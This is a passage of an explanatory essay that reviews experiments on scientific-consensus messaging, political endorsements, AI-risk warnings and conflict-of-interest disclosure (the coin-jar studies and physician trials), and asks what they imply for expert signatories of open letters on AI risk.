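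Shoker's point about attention also has some support. Strauss and his colleagues found that companies' research had moved away from problems with AI already in use. A company that talks about future catastrophes may also face fewer questions about present harms. But researchers do not seem to treat the two as alternatives. In the 2023 survey, more than half thought misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

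Company heads add little to the case that AI is dangerous when they warn the public, because they might have several reasons for doing so. Their specific proposals deserve more suspicion than their fears, because the details of a rule can favour one company over another, and a general survey of researchers doesn't help in judging those details.

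## Experiments on endorsement and disclosure

Experimenters can separate influence from selection by choosing at random who sees an endorsement or a disclosure. They have found that telling people experts agree changes what people believe experts think much more than it changes people's own opinions. Disclosure makes some audiences more sceptical, but in some experiments it has also made advisers more biased.

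### Telling people that scientists agree

The best-studied case is climate change. About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, but most people guess a lower figure. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes an experiment in which some of the 10,527 participants read a short message giving the 97% figure. Before seeing any message, participants underestimated the agreement by about 12 percentage points on average.

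The message raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which means a typical reader of the message would give a higher estimate than about 68% of people who did not read it, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which corresponds to 54% at most. The message did not directly increase support for public action. Two earlier reviews of similar experiments, most of them in the United States, found nearly the same pattern.

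The message had more effect on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right, so its effect was not limited to people who already agreed. But the participants were volunteers, and 68% had a university degree.

Campaigners on AI risk have no comparable agreement to report. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were divided over the risk of extinction, and an honest message would have to say so. Some of the agreement that exists is also shallow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation.

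Messages about scientific agreement can also increase support for AI research, as they did indirectly in two experiments described in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). The messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agreed, and higher estimates went with more favourable beliefs and more hope. Such indirect effects are weaker evidence than a difference between the groups, because researchers infer them partly from correlations between participants' answers.

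### When *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden

In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. The following summer, Zhang tested how people reacted to learning about the endorsement (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

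Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on being well informed and 0.63 lower on being unbiased. Biden supporters rated it only 0.11 higher on being well informed, and their rating of its impartiality did not reliably change. The endorsement persuaded hardly anybody; on three questions about which candidate was better at handling the pandemic or using science, Zhang could rule out any effect above 0.12 standard deviations.

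The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. When the survey offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters who had read about it also trusted US scientists in general less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

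Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who had been sure it did. This suggests that a surprising endorsement can reduce trust in the endorser more than a predictable one, although surprising newspaper endorsements also persuade more voters.

Most open letters on AI ask for a policy rather than endorse a candidate, which probably makes them less risky to sign. Zhang cites a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and others in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. That could change if AI regulation became as partisan as a presidential election. Zhang questioned people only once, so it is unclear how long the loss of trust lasts.

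### Warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI warnings. Some of the 10,800 American and British participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, or saw no headlines. In the first study, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A later study found a similar increase of 0.25. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants still thought more likely than catastrophe.

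Hoes and Gilardi's results are useful evidence against Sarah Shoker's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers, at least among the public. Organisers can learn little from them about the value of a famous signatory, because the headlines varied in subject and not in who gave the warning.

An experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv comes closer to testing expert influence. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), they followed more than 1,500 workers and gave some of them expert commentary on AI's effects on society. Commentary about benefits made sceptical workers more willing to let governments use AI, and commentary about risks such as racial bias made workers less willing. The change was still visible days later. But the workers may have responded mainly to the arguments in the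 commentary rather than to the experts' names.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% before the talk to 70% afterwards. The survey had no comparison group, and the audience started out far more worried than the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose median estimate was 5%. The audience had also chosen to attend, so their response to the talk is a poor guide to how a stranger would react to a list of names.

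Campaigners have also tested which warnings move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the least effective theme. The paper calls the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement the most successful attempt so far to get public and media attention for AI risk, but finds little strong evidence that such efforts increased public interest in regulation. The statement may still have influenced officials, which a test on the general public would not measure.

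To isolate the effect of a source, researchers have to give people the same warning from different sources. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) provides the raw data from such an experiment, in which 635 Chinese participants read information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. With only about 106 people per source, the experiment could easily miss an effect as small as those in the climate studies.

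### A jar of coins

Most arguments about disclosure go back to an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. About 150 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw several jars of coins, each only briefly and from a distance, and guessed their value. They earned more the closer they came. Advisers could examine the jars closely, and each then suggested a value to an estimator.

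The experimenters paid some advisers more when their estimator guessed accurately, so both wanted the same thing. They paid the others more when their estimator guessed too high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. Half of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict learned about it, and their advisers knew they would. The table gives approximate averages across the jars.

| Adviser earns more when the estimator's guess is | Does the estimator know? | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
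|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No conflict to disclose | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| High | No | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| High | Yes | $24.20 | $18.10 |

The conflict alone raised the average suggestion by almost $4, and disclosing it added another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing about $6.10 below the suggestion on average, compared with $3.40 for those who did not know. That extra discount of $2.70 was too small to offset the extra $4 of exaggeration. Estimators earned less and their advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed.

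### Why the advice got worse

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser deliberately inflates her suggestion because she expects the estimator to discount it. If she wants the estimator to write down $20 and expects him to take $4 off her suggestion, she can suggest $24. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a listener who knows the adviser's bias would not be fooled by this, but the estimators in the experiment corrected for only part of the exaggeration.

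Moral licensing concerns the adviser's conscience. People usually feel uneasy about misleading someone who trusts them. After a disclosure, an adviser may feel that the estimator "has been warned" and is now responsible for their own decision, so a biased suggestion seems fairer. An adviser who feels this way might exaggerate even if she expected the estimator not to discount her advice at all. The two explanations therefore call for different remedies, since hiding the estimator's reaction from the adviser would discourage only strategic exaggeration.

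Estimators also have trouble using disclosures. Cain writes in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that they benefit from a disclosure only if they can judge how much the conflict has affected the advice and correct for it, and if the disclosure does no uncorrected harm of its own. Judging the effect is hard because most people associate conflicts with deliberate corruption, whereas much of the bias is unintentional. Patients also often accept that doctors in general are biased, but not that their own doctor is.

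Correcting for the bias is hard because people tend to have trouble ignoring a number once they have it in mind. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses were skewed toward the meaningless date, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A number from an adviser will be even harder to ignore, because the adviser knows something about the question.

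A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), tested both explanations for the advisers' behaviour and again found that people discounted biased advice too little. People corrected for the bias better when they saw the biased advice directly beside unbiased advice.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

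### The pressure to help an adviser

Disclosure can also lead people to take advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain reported six experiments, several of which involved a choice between two lotteries. An adviser recommended the worse lottery and would be paid if the other person chose it. People who learned of the payment trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it.

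Before the disclosure, someone could turn down the advice just because they preferred the other lottery. Afterwards, turning it down also meant denying the adviser a payment they both knew about, and perhaps implying that the adviser was dishonest. A patient may feel similar pressure when a surgeon mentions that she needs one more volunteer for her study.

The researchers found that people felt less of this pressure when they learned about the conflict from someone other than the adviser, when the adviser did not know that they had learned about it, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. None of these conditions removes the conflict, so the advice may be just as biased, but people find it easier to refuse.

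### Do doctors discount company-funded research?

Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published the strongest contrary evidence in 2012, an experiment with 269 US physicians. As The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains, each physician read three summaries of trials of invented drugs. The summaries varied in the trial's rigour and in whether its funding came from a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or an unnamed source. The physicians recognised the more rigorous trials, but found company-funded trials less credible whatever their rigour.

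Two European teams then found no clear effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to judge an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. A smaller experiment, *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, found a very large effect, but its disclosure revealed a ghostwriter as well as financial ties.

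| Experiment | Readers | What some of them learned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 US physicians | Company funding, compared with NIH funding | Odds of being willing to prescribe about half as high |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | Company funding and the authors' ties | Confidence 0.4 points lower out of 10, not a reliable difference |
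| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | Company funding and one author's consultancy | Credibility 0.1 points lower out of 10, not a reliable difference |
| *Knowledge of ghostwriting* | 50 hospital clinicians | Ghostwriting and several financial ties | Credibility 1.4 standard deviations lower |

The French team designed its experiment to detect only a large effect, and its results are compatible with a drop of up to 1.3 points in confidence. The Dutch result is more precise and more puzzling. The psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they did not apply this to the study they were rating. They did show scepticism when the trial's result favoured the new drug, rating it 0.8 points lower.

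The studies may disagree partly because Kesselheim's physicians each saw three summaries with different funding, while the French and Dutch doctors saw only one. A comparison makes a disclosure easier to use, as it did when Cain and colleagues put biased advice beside unbiased advice. Seeing three summaries may also have led some physicians to guess what the experiment was about.

Readers who discount company-funded research may discount it by the wrong amount. The Incidental Economist points out that some scepticism is rational because companies have withheld data and hired ghostwriters, which a reader cannot detect from a summary. But the physicians in Kesselheim's experiment discounted even the most rigorous trials, so companies lost credibility whether the study they funded was excellent or poor.

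Earlier research summarised in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* found that disclosing company funding reduced people's trust in researchers, but conflicts of interest did not seem to make people much less likely to enrol in a trial. In a US field trial cited in *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, letters telling patients about their doctors' conflicts of interest did not change trust in the doctors overall. About a fifth of the patients who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

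*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the conflicting experiments and sides with those who doubt that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, whereas real advisers are often biased without knowing it. The argument is plausible, but Cain ran the original coin-jar experiment, so he had already taken a position on this question. Many of the best-known findings against disclosure come from a small group of collaborators centered on Cain, Loewenstein and Sah, so independent tests are especially valuable.

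### When experts can avoid the conflict

The coin-jar advisers could not choose how they were paid. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice and found that many rejected conflicts of interest that they would have to disclose. These advisers could then truthfully tell people that they had no conflict, and their advice was less biased. On this evidence, disclosure works better by deterring experts from accepting conflicts than by warning their audience.

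Experts can also avoid disclosure while keeping their conflicts of interest. Cain found that a disclosure requirement can motivate advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. For example, an expert could keep each shareholding just below the EU panel's threshold.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that studies of US laws requiring drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors show both kinds of response. After Massachusetts introduced such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both generic and branded, so it is hard to say whether patients were better off. A national law had little effect on average payments, but companies began to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that published payments, the amounts later fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose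 for those who had accepted more. Publicity may have deterred the doctors with the weakest ties to drug companies but not those with the strongest.

### From coin jars to open letters

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether readers of a statement about AI react to its signatories' financial ties. The coin-jar estimators were told about their adviser's payment and had little else to think about. Someone who skims an open letter may notice one famous name and miss a disclosure further down the page. Disclosing a signatory's ties is therefore likely to have smaller benefits and smaller harms than disclosure had in the laboratory.

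Signatories also have less room to exaggerate than the coin-jar advisers did, because someone else wrote the text. Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing are a greater danger when experts choose their own words, as in testimony or private advice. A computer scientist who first tells a senator that she owns part of a safety-testing company might then feel freer to recommend a very strict law. If she gives a figure, such as a 20% chance of disaster, it may influence the senator even if he decides not to rely on it.

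The pressure to help an adviser should hardly affect a stranger who reads a letter alone, but it could affect people in a small field who know each other. If a friend asks someone to sign a statement and discloses that her group's next grant depends on the statement's success, the disclosure makes it harder to say no. Organisers can reduce this pressure by letting people reply privately to someone other than the friend and by giving them a few days to withdraw.

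The effect of larger stakes is less clear. Students who exaggerated the value of a jar gained a few dollars at a stranger's expense. AI experts may have millions of dollars in shares, which gives them a stronger temptation to exaggerate. They also have a reputation to lose, though this protects their audience less when nobody can check a forecast for years.

Critics and rivals could make disclosure more useful than it was in the experiments by explaining what a tie means and how it might affect the advice, as Pirate Wires did with Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. They can also use an honest disclosure to dismiss a sound argument. The physicians in Kesselheim's experiment marked down good trials along with bad ones, even with no opponent urging them to. An expert who discloses a tie may therefore look worse than people with larger interests who keep quiet. Asking about shares on every sign-up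 form would avoid this and let readers compare people with and without ties.

The deterrent effect is the finding most likely to apply to AI experts, because they can often choose whether to accept shares or a paid post. Hendrycks declined shares in xAI to avoid a conflict, but one case is not enough to tell what a disclosure rule would do. Such a rule would have less effect on friendships and past predictions, which people cannot easily give up.

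Researchers could test much of this cheaply by showing two randomly assigned groups the same statement with the same names, and adding "owns AI shares" beside some of the names for one group. They would need roughly 1,600 readers in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the climate message's effect on beliefs. Zhang had more readers than that in each half of the *Nature* experiment.
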